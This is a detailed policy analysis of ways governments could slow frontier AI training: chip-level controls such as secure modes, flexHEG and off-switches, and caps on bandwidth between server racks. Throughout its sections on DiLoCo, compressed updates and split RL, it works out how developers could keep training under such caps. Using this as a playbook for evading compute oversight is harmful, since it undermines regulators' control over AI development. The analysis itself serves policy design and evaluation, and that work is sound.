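Some chips can already provide evidence about the software they run. In a secure execution mode, the hardware isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs a record of what the operator loaded, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An auditor with the full logs could check this record against the developer's declared training run. The aim is for developers eventually to prove claims about their training runs without revealing their code or data.

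In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought auditors could soon start checking signed records by hand. By then Nvidia had released an early version of its secure mode, but it worked only within a single server, so it could not cover a frontier training run. A year later Ansari wrote that the mode still didn't support work spread across several chips, though he relied on earlier research. He also noted that Nvidia had promised wider support in its next generation, so the limit may not last long.

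Fleet Intelligence uses part of the same technology. It checks daily that the firmware is genuine and unaltered on chips from Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A licensing scheme would need much the same check, but a chip that passes can still run any model.

The bigger limitation is that a developer can turn the secure mode off. The lack of a signed record would look suspicious to a regulator, but training would continue at full speed. Secure modes slow training only if a missing record has consequences, such as a fine or the loss of a licence.

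### A separate processor in a sealed case

The most ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would check computation and block it from within one package. A small secure processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, and a tamper-proof case would enclose both. The processor could read, encrypt or block any data entering or leaving the chip. It could count the operations in a training run and stop the run at a limit, or prevent more than a set number of chips from working together. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the chip.

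Petrie, Aarne and colleagues expected the research and development to take "several years" (*Interim Report*, August 2024). They were also building a demonstration from standard parts for under $5,000 a unit, without all the security the real device would need. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne aimed to deploy the devices on a large scale by 2027, so that they could go into the data centres planned for the rest of the decade.

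That goal was hard to reconcile with their own estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years (2026 to 2029). They hoped to save time by attaching separately made parts to existing machines. As of April 2026, Ansari still rated flexHEG as needing research and development, the second-lowest of his four ratings. Large-scale deployment in 2027 now looks very unlikely.

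The CNAS report *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) proposed a hardened security module on every data-centre AI chip, which would block the chip if its firmware or licence was out of date. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate physical security. If they had started at once, they would have finished between July 2025 and January 2028. The first date has passed without such a module, and the second is about a year away. But the estimate assumed a serious effort by the chipmakers, and there is little public sign of one. A government that ordered the work now should probably still expect it to take at least 18 months.

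### Off-switches throughout the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip, because a single security module gives an attacker one target. Each block would control some essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. It would start with a usage allowance of zero. To get more, it would produce a random number and wait for the regulator to sign it. If the allowance ran out, that part of the chip would stop and the whole computation would fail. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

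Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. The blocks would use standard components.

The main drawback is delay, because nobody can add these circuits to a finished chip. The 2025 paper gives no schedule, except that hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture. Petrie's 2024 paper estimated that licensing in new hardware was two to four years away. Ansari again found that the idea needed research and development.

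### How quickly new chips would outnumber old ones

Even once a control has been designed, it affects only chips made afterwards, but the world's stock of AI chips is growing so fast that these would soon be the majority. The table below assumes that every new chip carries a control from a certain date, when the stock is 20 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's tentative estimate for spring 2026. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. The main case assumes that the total stock grows at the same rate and that no old chip wears out. The last column assumes that sales stay flat at their starting level, about 18 million H100-equivalents a year.

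| Time since the control began | Chips without it | Chips with it | Share with it | Share if sales stay flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 million | 30 million | 60% | 48% |
| 2 years | 20 million | 105 million | 84% | 65% |
| 3 years | 20 million | 293 million | 94% | 73% |

The starting stock affects the number of uncontrolled chips but not the percentages. If chipmakers needed two years to prepare the control, the stock would grow to 125 million H100-equivalents in that time, and none of those chips would have the control. Waiting for a more secure design therefore leaves far more computing power permanently uncontrolled.

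Twenty million old chips would also be more than enough for large training runs. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3×10²⁶ operations in three months, 30 times the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The old stock could in principle supply 200 groups of that size. Most of the chips would be in use or unavailable, but a determined developer would need only a small fraction of them.

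Petrie and Aarne use an earlier Epoch AI analysis to estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its replacement launches. Adding one to four years for design gives a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If chipmakers started now, controlled chips would replace the old ones in frontier development between 2030 and 2034. A policy meant to slow AI may take longer, because old chips normally fall behind when training runs outgrow them. If the control held back runs on new chips, the old ones would stay competitive for longer.

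### Whose chip is it?

CNAS argues that only a small number of allied countries would need to cooperate to put a control into all the most advanced chips, because those countries hold the whole supply chain. That also gives rivals a reason to distrust the chips. After American politicians called for location checks, China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about possible back doors, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Nvidia strongly denied that its chips have any. A licence would worry China more than a location check, because an American regulator could stop the chips just by withholding a signature. For this reason, Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political.

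The flexHEG proposal is meant to address this with open designs that anyone can inspect and rules that change only when enough of the agreed parties sign. But if a chip needed regular updates, any government whose signature was essential could halt it by refusing to sign. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose letting owners return permanently to a basic set of rules, such as a maximum number of chips working together. This would make the chip more acceptable to a rival but limit how far anyone could tighten the rules in an emergency.

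Firmware licensing is the only one of these controls that could plausibly stop existing chips within a year, and it would work mainly on companies under the jurisdiction of a government that can also compel the chipmaker. A reasonable guess is that it would take six to twelve months from the order. If the chipmakers had already written and tested the firmware, installation might take only weeks. Location checks could start as quickly but wouldn't slow training by themselves, and secure modes would need to be backed by some penalty. A government that wanted to stop training within a month would still do better to order the chips switched off. It could later use licences to keep them off with fewer inspectors.

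## Cutting and capping the links between server racks

A government could leave chips on but restrict how much data passes between groups of them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace the idea to Kulp and colleagues, who in 2024 proposed a "fixed set" of chips that could exchange data quickly with each other but not with chips outside the set. In a modern data centre, the obvious choice for such a set is a rack.

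The fast cables that carry gradients between racks make up the back-end network. A slower front-end network carries users' prompts, the model's responses and, occasionally, the weights of a new model. To apply the measure, engineers unplug the back-end network, then cap the front-end network at a speed that lets text through but is far too slow for gradients.

### Why unplugging the fast cables may do little

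DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, so at two bytes per weight its gradient is about 1.34 terabytes (TB, or 1,000 gigabytes). Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that in ordinary training, each copy of the model would have to send and receive that much data at every ten-second step.

SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists a back-end connection of 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes (GB), per second for each H100. A rack of 72 chips with such connections could send 3.6 TB per second, so sending the gradient would take about 0.4 seconds. The front-end network is slower, but perhaps not by much. If each of the rack's 18 trays had one 400-gigabit connection to it, the rack could send 0.9 TB per second. Sending the gradient would then take 1.5 seconds, making a ten-second step about a tenth longer. Shared switches elsewhere in the building might slow the transfer further, but a government that only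 unplugged the back-end cables couldn't count on that.

The second step matters much more. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer suggests replacing the fast cables with copper ones that run at internet speeds, such as 100 megabytes per second. If these were the only links out of the rack, sending one gradient would take 3.7 hours, and ordinary training would slow more than a thousandfold.

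Unplugging cables is quick, and an inspector can see whether someone has done it. It is more complicated in older data centres, where only eight H100s share the fastest links, so a large model occupies several servers even when answering questions. A rule for these machines would have to leave groups of servers connected, and engineers would have to define those groups separately for each type of data centre.

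### How low could the cap go?

A cap should be as low as customers' needs allow, but estimates of those needs differ widely. Sarbakysh and Moskvin start from measurements of DeepSeek-R1, which produces at most about 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second on each chip. At two bytes per token, 72 chips need about 1.4 MB per second.

Clymer gets a much lower figure from Google's traffic. Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month in 2025 and had computing power equal to roughly 3 million H100s, or 30,000 racks of 100. That is about 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes (KB), per second for each rack, so he thinks a cap of 100 KB per second would be close to the minimum. But this averages over all of Google's chips, including those that were training models or standing idle, so a rack that served customers all day would need more.

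Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* recommends the highest cap, 125 MB per second in each direction, averaged over a minute. This is based on Lucid's estimate that a busy rack takes in 5 to 6 MB of text per second, including encryption and formatting overhead, or 30 to 60 MB if users send mostly images. Lucid is a start-up that builds tools for checking what AI chips are doing, so it has an interest in such schemes going ahead.

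The highest of these caps is 1,250 times the lowest. A cap of 100 KB per second would allow little besides text, a serious restriction now that AI agents process screenshots and users upload photographs. Lucid's cap would inconvenience hardly anyone but would let through far more training traffic.

Loading a model is slow under any of the lower caps. Even at one byte per weight, DeepSeek-R1 would take nearly eight days to reach a rack at 1 MB per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts above the cap, or having the verifier store approved models on a server it trusts and load them over a fast connection. The second option seems safer, because bursts allowed for loading new weights could also be used to transfer the results of training.

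### A test on four chips

In July 2026 Sarbakysh and Moskvin published the first public test of whether the two activities can be told apart by their traffic. They rented two servers from Microsoft's cloud, each with two A100 chips (an older Nvidia model), and joined them with a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. They ran a range of jobs while a small program on each server counted the data crossing the link.

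The servers trained a standard language model with 8 billion weights and a smaller one, Mixtral, a "mixture of experts" model that uses only some of its weights for each token. For inference, they answered text queries with a 70-billion-weight model, drew pictures from captions and made five-second videos. In the last job, they trained the 8-billion-weight model with DiLoCo, a method that needs little communication. Each server trained alone for 500 steps before the two combined their results.

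| Job | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB per second |
| DiLoCo training | none, then spikes of 150 to 200 MB per second |
| Image generation | peaks near 700 KB per second |
| Text generation | about 10 KB per second |

Video generation sent less data than image generation because each clip took so long to compute. Ordinary training sent far more than the other workloads, and an alarm set at 1 MB per second would detect both it and DiLoCo's spikes in traffic.

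Sarbakysh and Moskvin go further and say that a hard cap of 1 MB per second would prevent the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. This is clearly right for ordinary training. Their ordinary run sent over 10 TB, which would take at least 116 days at that speed. But DiLoCo cut the total to about 100 GB, which would take 28 hours, or about 14 if the total counts both directions. The ordinary run probably lasted about an hour and a half at 2 GB per second, so the cap would have slowed the DiLoCo run by roughly ten- to twentyfold, and it could still have finished. The researchers argue that training for longer isn't a major concern because a reasonable limit would slow it by, for instance, a hundredfold, but their own test doesn't quite support that.

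The experiment was also very small. Frontier developers use far more chips with much faster links, and their inference may produce more traffic than these simple jobs did. The experiment tested only the most basic form of DiLoCo and did not test reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable" because the counting program ran on the operator's own computers, where a dishonest operator could make it report anything.

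### Who controls the limiter?

Software limits would suit a company willing to comply. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a small engineering team could install them with a couple of person-weeks of work, and Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic to make its model weights harder to steal. A regulator that didn't trust the operator would want the limit in separate hardware.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, has built a prototype that, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, uses a network processor called a DPU to limit the traffic of each tray, the drawer that holds a few of a rack's chips. Amodo is also an interested party. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues for verification and describes what Amodo and Lucid are building. Still, the prototype is good evidence that ordinary parts can limit this traffic.

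The newest racks may already contain parts suitable for capping these links. Nvidia puts a DPU in the compute trays of its Vera Rubin racks and connects it directly to the cards that serve the back-end network, so that cloud companies can use it to manage that network. A domestic regulator could perhaps order companies to set a cap through the DPU. A rival state would probably insist on its own device at the edge of the rack rather than rely on an American-made processor.

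Clymer thinks that with a year of preparation, governments could securely remove the fast cables and install limiters set to about 100 KB per second. A year sounds reasonable for a treaty between rivals, since inspectors would also have to look for undeclared connections, including wireless ones. Within one country, a few weeks might be enough for the first version if the companies cooperated.

### Why bigger batches don't solve the problem

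The most obvious way for a developer to keep training under such a cap is to have the racks communicate less often by processing more text before each exchange, but this helps only up to a point.

A gradient computed from a small batch of text is a noisy estimate of how the weights should change, because the batch may not be typical. A bigger batch averages out some of the noise, so the developer can take larger or more reliable steps and needs fewer of them. At first, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps. Beyond what is called the critical batch size, the gradient is already accurate and more text barely improves it. The developer then uses more compute to reach the same result and saves little time.

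More data can't replace steps because the best direction changes as the model learns, and the developer has to take each step to find out which direction the next one should go. Clymer reads the published evidence as showing that strong models need at least thousands of sequential steps and that training runs are already near the critical batch size. The critical batch size rises as models grow, but more slowly than developers scale up their runs. He concludes that larger batches could cut communication by less than a factor of ten.

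A hypothetical example shows that this is far from enough. A developer wants to train a model with a trillion weights on 10 trillion tokens, in batches of 20 million, which takes 500,000 steps. It makes the batches ten times larger without needing more text, which cuts the run to 50,000 steps. Each step requires sending a 2 TB gradient, which takes 2.3 days under a cap of 10 MB per second, so the run would last more than 300 years.

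### Training that rarely communicates

Low-communication training gets round this limit because each copy of the model keeps training between exchanges. Google researchers introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo, in 2023. Each group of chips starts from the same weights, trains for perhaps 500 steps on its own share of the text, and then subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The groups average these differences, called pseudo-gradients, apply the average to the shared model, and start again. With eight groups and small models, DiLoCo matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

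Google's 2025 follow-up, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in parts, lets the chips keep working while data is in transit, and rounds each number it sends to four bits. Clymer thinks Google's papers together show a roughly 2,000-fold reduction in communication with little loss of quality.

SparseLoCo, also from 2025, sends much less at each exchange. It divides the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each, using two bits for each number's rounded value and twelve for its position. Each group keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next update, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent. This shrinks a block from 131,072 bits, at the usual 32 bits per number, to 896, a factor of 146. Similar compression might have reduced the four-chip experiment's 100 GB to around 1 GB, which would take 17 minutes to send under a cap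 of 1 MB per second.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest openly documented run with this method, which trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the public internet. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, usually with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips each, and exchanged updates every 30 steps. The paper reports 70 seconds of data exchange after every 20 minutes of computing, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run of this kind, trained a model with only 10 billion weights and spent 8.3 minutes exchanging data after every 38 minutes of computing.

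The run shows that training over the internet works, which looks very bad for a cap, but it is weaker evidence about training at exactly 14 MB per second because the reported figures don't fit together. The paper reports that participants' uploads were limited to 110 megabits per second, or about 14 MB per second, which is near the middle of the proposed range. A compressed update for this model is about 2 GB and would take well over two minutes to send at that speed. Each participant also had to download everyone else's updates, which would take about ten minutes at the stated 500 megabits per second. Either many participants had faster connections or some of the transfer went on while the chips were computing.

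The model's performance is respectable but dated. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad exam, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, a similarly sized Meta model from 2023 that was trained on nearly twice as much text. It did somewhat worse than Meta's model on two tests of common sense. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, calls it a model "you would've been pleased to play with in 2023 or 2024". Nobody trained the same model on the same text in the ordinary way, so the comparison can't show how much the method lowered the model's quality.

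0G, a company that sells decentralised AI services, says its DiLoCoX framework, published in June 2025, scaled further, to 107 billion weights, with communication 357 times more efficient than usual. But 0G describes DiLoCoX as a framework, whereas Covenant-72B is a finished model that anyone can download.

### A trillion weights at 10 MB per second

Covenant-72B took about 5×10²³ operations to train, far fewer than a frontier run, but its compression can still give a rough idea of how a cap would affect a larger run. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion weights. Each rack holds one copy and exchanges updates with the others after every 30 steps, which take five minutes to compute at ten seconds each. The compressed update is about 27 GB, which takes 46 minutes to send under a cap of 10 MB per second. Training therefore takes about ten times as long as it would without the cap.

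| Cap per rack, per second | Time to send an ordinary gradient | Time to send a compressed update | Slowdown with compressed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 KB | 231 days | 3.2 days | about 900 times |
| 1 MB | 23 days | 7.6 hours | about 90 times |
| 10 MB | 2.3 days | 46 minutes | about 10 times |
| 125 MB | 4.4 hours | 3.6 minutes | less than 2 times |

The cap slows training more here than it did for Covenant-72B, mainly because the update is 14 times larger and a full rack finishes its 30 steps faster than eight chips do. A cap of 100 KB per second would make even compressed training nearly hopeless, while a cap of 125 MB per second would hardly slow it.

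These slowdowns could easily be too low, because they count only the time a rack needs to send its own update. In Covenant-72B, each participant also downloaded everyone else's updates. With 20 racks, those downloads alone would take more than 14 hours at 10 MB per second, a slowdown of over 170 times. A developer could avoid downloading every update to every rack by adding them up on a computer outside the racks and sending back only the total. But each rack leaves out different numbers from its update, so the total has far fewer gaps than any single update and compresses less well. Covenant-72B didn't test whether training still works if the total is compressed as heavily as the individual updates.

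A frontier run would also need hundreds or thousands of racks. Averaging that many copies probably runs into a limit like the critical batch size again, because the thousandth copy adds little to the others. How quickly the benefit shrinks at that scale may be the most important unknown for anyone outside the leading companies.

The estimates could instead be too high if developers can exchange updates less often. With one exchange every 500 steps, sending the same update would take 46 minutes for every 83 minutes of computing. The chips could keep computing during the transfer, so a cap of 10 MB per second would not slow them down. But Lidin and colleagues warn that exchanging less often makes the model worse, and INTELLECT-1 went only 100 steps between exchanges.

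Clymer raises the more radical possibility of training separate "expert" models on different subjects and merging them later. In one paper, each expert trained for about 10,000 H100-hours before the merge. A rack equal to 100 H100s would take four days to do that much work, and in that time it could send 3.5 TB under a cap of 10 MB per second. That is enough for a trillion uncompressed weights. Going from that paper to a frontier model is a big jump, since a model that learns programming and medicine together probably gains something from the combination. But no known law sets a minimum amount of communication. Clymer notes that a gradient can't contain more information than the text that produced it, and the text may be a million times smaller than the gradient.

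A cap of about 10 MB per second would make ordinary pretraining impossible and would probably slow the best published alternative by a factor of ten or more at first. That slowdown could shrink over the following years, because the cap would give companies a strong reason to improve these methods.

### Models too large for one rack

All these methods require each group of chips to hold a complete copy of the model, which gets harder as models grow. Training takes more memory than inference because the software also has to store gradients and running averages. Lucid Computing assumes 8 bytes per weight for a very memory-efficient method and 16 for a conventional one. At those rates, a trillion weights need 8 to 16 TB, and a current 72-chip rack has 13.5 TB of its fastest memory. The example above was therefore about as large as one rack can handle without using slower memory.

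Lucid's design would group chips into pods of a fixed size, so that a pod can serve today's largest models but cannot hold a much bigger one for training. Lucid assumes that today's largest models have about 6 trillion weights. For a model ten times that size, the data held in memory during training would fill 16 to 36 racks, so a single copy of the model would have to be split across many pods. Every token's intermediate results would then have to pass from pod to pod, forwards and backwards, through the capped links.

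To make this harder still, a router would send each request to a random pod. A pod couldn't direct its result to a particular pod, and only about one pod in 16 would hold the part of the model needed next. Under these assumptions, Lucid Computing estimates that training would take at least 350 times as much chip time. A run of about 10²⁷ operations would occupy 10,000 racks for about four years.

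Random routing accounts for most of that figure. If the operator could choose which pods sat behind each router, the slowdown might drop to a factor of about 25, so an auditor would have to assign the pods and reshuffle them regularly. The design would also burden honest companies, because an agent's web searches and programs would have to run outside the pods and the random routing would make serving models less efficient.

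The estimates also deserve some caution because an AI research tool generated the appendix with the calculations, though Lucid's own designers wrote the main text. The arithmetic behind the 350-fold figure is correct. But the appendix gives the largest public DiLoCo-style runs as about 10 billion weights, which was out of date once Covenant-72B appeared. It also leaves out training that fits inside one pod, so the figure doesn't cover training a new trillion-weight model, which Lucid's generous cap would barely slow. Nobody has built the system yet, but Lucid plans to test a first version against a team of attackers at a partner's data centre.

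## Why reinforcement learning is harder to restrict

A cap on network traffic slows pretraining because the copies of a model have to keep exchanging updates. In reinforcement learning (RL), most of the chips only run the model and send out the text it produces. Any cap that lets customers keep using the model must also let this kind of text through.

### One cycle of training

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) published most of the numbers from their training run in *INTELLECT-2*, which makes the run a good example. Their company, Prime Intellect, trained a model with 32 billion weights. Contributors around the world generated the rollouts on their own chips, and one trusted cluster updated the weights.

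In each cycle, the model tried 256 maths and programming problems 16 times each, giving 4,096 rollouts. Software scored each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, with a small penalty for missing a target length. The training method, GRPO, then took each score, subtracted the average for that problem's 16 answers, and divided by their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, for example, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then made answers with positive numbers more likely and those with negative numbers less likely.

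If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every number is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The team therefore kept generating rollouts until it had a full batch of useful ones. The cluster then updated the weights eight times, using 512 rollouts each time, and sent the new weights for use in a later cycle.

| Step | Kind of work | What crosses between racks |
|---|---|---|
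| Generate rollouts | Inference | Text |
| Score them | Running tests or comparing answers | Text |
| Select the useful ones | Sorting | Almost nothing |
| Update the weights | Training | Gradients, if the work fills several racks |
| Send out the new weights | Copying | Changed weights, in one direction |

Only the update needs heavy two-way communication, and only among the chips performing it. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes generation, which is easy to spread across chips and needs little memory, from updates, which need a lot of memory and communication.

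Sending out the weights can also involve a lot of data, but every rack can receive the same file at the same time, so adding racks needn't make the wait longer. In low-communication pretraining, by contrast, each additional group produces its own update that the others need.

### How much of training is reinforcement learning?

The leading companies don't publish the share of compute they spend on reinforcement learning (RL), so the evidence is patchy. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that major capability gains were coming from more RL compute and that the labs were "laser focused" on scaling it.

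Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes AI coding software, disclosed using more compute on reinforcement learning (RL) for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the underlying model. Cursor had scaled up RL twentyfold on the same pretrained base. This is a marketing blog's account of a company's statement, and one coding model may not be typical. Epoch AI describes the public data on RL scaling as thin, and thinks RL has probably become substantially more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

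RL also uses more chip time per operation than pretraining. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed during RL, compared with 15% to 35% during pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of operations takes twice as long in RL.

Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating rollouts, which are the model's attempts at problems. INTELLECT-2 used about 4.5 times as much compute for inference as for updates, so inference took about 82% of the total. Jaghouar and colleagues expect that share to rise because models fail more often as they move on to harder problems, so developers have to generate more attempts for each useful one.

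### Splitting the work in two

In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer argues that developers could still do reinforcement learning under an inference-only rule. A developer could generate rollouts on its restricted servers and update the weights on a small share of compute outside the restriction. He assumes that share is 5% and thinks training could continue at close to its previous efficiency.

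INTELLECT-2 gives a rough check on the 5%. At its ratio of rollout generation to updates, a developer free to choose how to divide its chips would put about 18% of them on updates. With only 5% on updates, it could train on about a quarter as many rollouts in the same time, and the other 95% would generate about four rollouts for every one it could use. The split therefore works well only if selecting the best quarter of the rollouts makes up for training on fewer of them.

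### How few rollouts can a developer keep?

Xu and colleagues tested this kind of selection on models with 3 to 7 billion weights, using school-level maths, harder maths and chemistry questions. They generated many rollouts for each problem and kept the subset whose scores varied most. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, this means keeping half from the best and half from the worst. In all six set-ups, selection reached the ordinary method's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster.

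They then varied how many of the 64 rollouts per problem they kept. Accuracy fell little until they kept only four, or one in sixteen. This test used one model with 3 billion weights, on grade-school maths, on a single chip. They recommend keeping between a quarter and a half of the rollouts.

Keeping a quarter looks reasonable, at least for small models. But the 1.7-fold gain comes partly from time saved on updates, so it doesn't show that a quarter of the training gives the same learning. If selection made up for none of the lost updates, RL would run three to four times slower.

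Clymer goes further, suggesting that keeping only the best 5% would hardly slow learning and that keeping 1% probably wouldn't be a big problem either. The down-sampling study doesn't support this, because accuracy began to suffer when slightly more than 5% was kept, and 1% is far below that point.

But the number of answers kept may matter more than the ratio. Four answers to a problem leave very little to compare, whereas a developer that generated 6,400 and kept 64 would have the same 1% ratio as in Clymer's case but much more to learn from. However, Xu and colleagues found little benefit in generating more than 64 answers per problem, and worse results beyond 128. Part of that decline came from their single chip running short of memory, which wouldn't be a problem for a company with thousands of racks.

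### How old can the weights be?

While new weights are being sent, the restricted servers keep generating rollouts with old ones, a problem researchers call staleness. Some staleness is normal because developers often generate rollouts and update the weights at the same time instead of waiting for the slowest rollout to finish. Jaghouar and colleagues list Meta's Llama 4 among the large models trained this way.

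Before their main run, the researchers tested different delays on a model with 1.5 billion weights. The model learned as well as it did with the ordinary method, even when the rollouts came from weights four steps old. The researchers used a two-step delay for the 32-billion-weight model and wrote that longer delays needed more study.

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how infrequently rollout servers could receive new weights before training collapsed. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights on 7,500 maths problems, sending new weights to the servers every 8, 16 or 32 updates. They also varied the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Doubling the gap between transfers from 8 to 16 updates halved the highest learning rate that stayed stable in their tests, from 2×10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷. With 32 updates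 between transfers, the 3-billion-weight model collapsed after 320 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, but was still stable after about 1,400 at 8×10⁻⁸. Some unstable runs improved for a while before suddenly losing their gains.

If the gap multiplied by the learning rate has a fixed ceiling, the model can change only so much between deliveries of new weights. Making more updates while waiting doesn't help, because each one has to be smaller. The pace of learning then depends on how often new weights arrive, so a bandwidth cap that made deliveries a hundred times rarer could slow RL by roughly a hundredfold.

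That is a big extrapolation from small models. Song and colleagues also deliberately used plain GRPO, without the corrections developers have invented for stale rollouts. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reviews several of these corrections, including methods that limit the influence of stale rollouts, and proposes a system that rejects the stalest rollouts when it has enough others. Such corrections probably allow longer gaps, though these tests don't show how much longer. Larger models may need shorter gaps. Jaghouar and colleagues saw growing instability in both of their 32-billion-weight models under conditions in which smaller models stayed stable.

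### How small can an update be?

Developers can send weights more often if they send less each time. LoRA, one such method, freezes the original weights, trains a pair of thin matrices for each large one, and adds the pair's product to the large matrix. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, LoRA at rank 64 trains 524,288 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 3%. The share is smaller for wider matrices. Xu and colleagues used rank 64 in four of their six set-ups, and the models learned, but all of those models were small.

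Another method still trains all the weights but takes advantage of rounding. Training software normally stores weights in a precise 32-bit format but runs the model on copies rounded to 16 bits. The usual 16-bit format can't represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight. Most of the changes RL makes are so small that they disappear in the rounding, so the servers generating rollouts don't need them yet. These changes build up in the 32-bit copy until they are large enough to change the rounded weights.

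Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that in five models with up to 7 billion weights, about 99% of the rounded weights stayed exactly the same from one update to the next, and more than 98% did over eight updates. In a run over the public internet, they sent only the changed weights of a 7-billion-weight model. Each update averaged 108 MB instead of 14 GB, and the receiving servers could rebuild the rounded model exactly. This is much better than in pretraining, where strong compression loses information.

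The pattern seems to hold for much larger models. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that each update left at least 98% of the rounded weights unchanged in models with 8 to 671 billion weights. They calculate that an update for the largest model would shrink from 1,342 GB to about 31 GB. Further lossless compression might roughly halve that.

Clymer imagines dividing a 100 GB model into 32 independent "experts" of about 3 GB each and putting one on each server. By the ratio in Hu and colleagues' calculation, 3 GB would also be enough to update an undivided model with about 65 billion weights. Sending 3 GB at 100 KB per second takes a little over eight hours.

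| What the developer sends | Size | At 100 KB per second | At 1 MB per second | At 10 MB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed weights, 7-billion-weight model | 108 MB | 18 minutes | 2 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Clymer's example | 3 GB | 8.3 hours | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Changed weights, 671-billion-weight model | 31 GB | 3.6 days | 8.6 hours | 52 minutes |
| All weights, INTELLECT-2 | 62 GB | 7.2 days | 17 hours | 1.7 hours |
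| All weights, 671-billion-weight model | 1,342 GB | 155 days | 16 days | 37 hours |

Suppose a run needs 500 deliveries of 3 GB each. One delivery every five minutes is about what Clymer considers typical, and at that rate all 500 would take less than two days. With a cap of 100 KB per second, they would take about 174 days. A cap of 10 MB per second would not slow the run, because each delivery would still take only five minutes.

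Clymer doubts that an eight-hour gap would do much harm, because rollouts are getting longer. He may be right about long tasks. A model that spends eight hours on each programming task can't learn from the result any sooner, so new weights every eight hours may be enough. But for short maths problems, the same gap could cover around a hundred ordinary updates, far more than the 32 in Song and colleagues' tests, and the developer would have to slow the model's learning a lot.

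Each rack also has to send out its rollouts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-chip rack generates at most about 1.4 MB of text per second. Under the 100 KB cap, it could send out about one rollout in fourteen, which is close to the fraction at which losses began to appear in the down-sampling study. The looser caps would hardly limit this traffic.

A cap of 10 MB per second would probably slow pretraining by a factor of ten or more at first, but it might slow RL on a 671-billion-weight model only slightly. INTELLECT-2's cluster took about 22 minutes to do its share of each cycle. Sending 31 GB under this cap would take 52 minutes, and better compression could bring that close to 22. A cap of 100 KB per second would be a serious obstacle for a model of this size unless its rollouts lasted for days.

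### What developers have done outside a single data centre

INTELLECT-2 sent its full 62 GB of weights over ordinary internet connections in an average of 14 minutes. Because the servers kept working with older weights during the transfer, the training cluster spent little time idle. But the model improved only slightly over its starting point, QwQ-32B, an open model that had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning.

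| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The run is good evidence that the communication works but weak evidence that the approach can produce a much better model. Prime Intellect's next technical report, *INTELLECT-3* (2025), again covers asynchronous training and adds a way to replace the weights while rollouts are still in progress.

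Cursor's Composer 2 may be a more informative case. According to Hu and colleagues, Cursor generated rollouts on clusters in different places, and each cluster rebuilt the current weights from a chain of small changes kept in ordinary cloud storage. They put the model's size at about a terabyte, so a commercial developer has already separated updates from rollouts for a very large model. But Cursor hasn't published all the details of the method, and it had no reason to keep to a limit as tight as 1 MB per second.

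Even the updating step can be spread out. Miahi and Belilovsky divided it among four groups of chips that trained separately and then merged their changes. For a 7-billion-weight model, each group sent 1.77 GB per merge instead of 30.5 GB, with no clear loss of accuracy. RL needs less communication overall than pretraining, but its updating step needs more frequent merges. Staleness limited the groups to eight updates between merges for one family of models and four for another, compared with hundreds in some pretraining runs.

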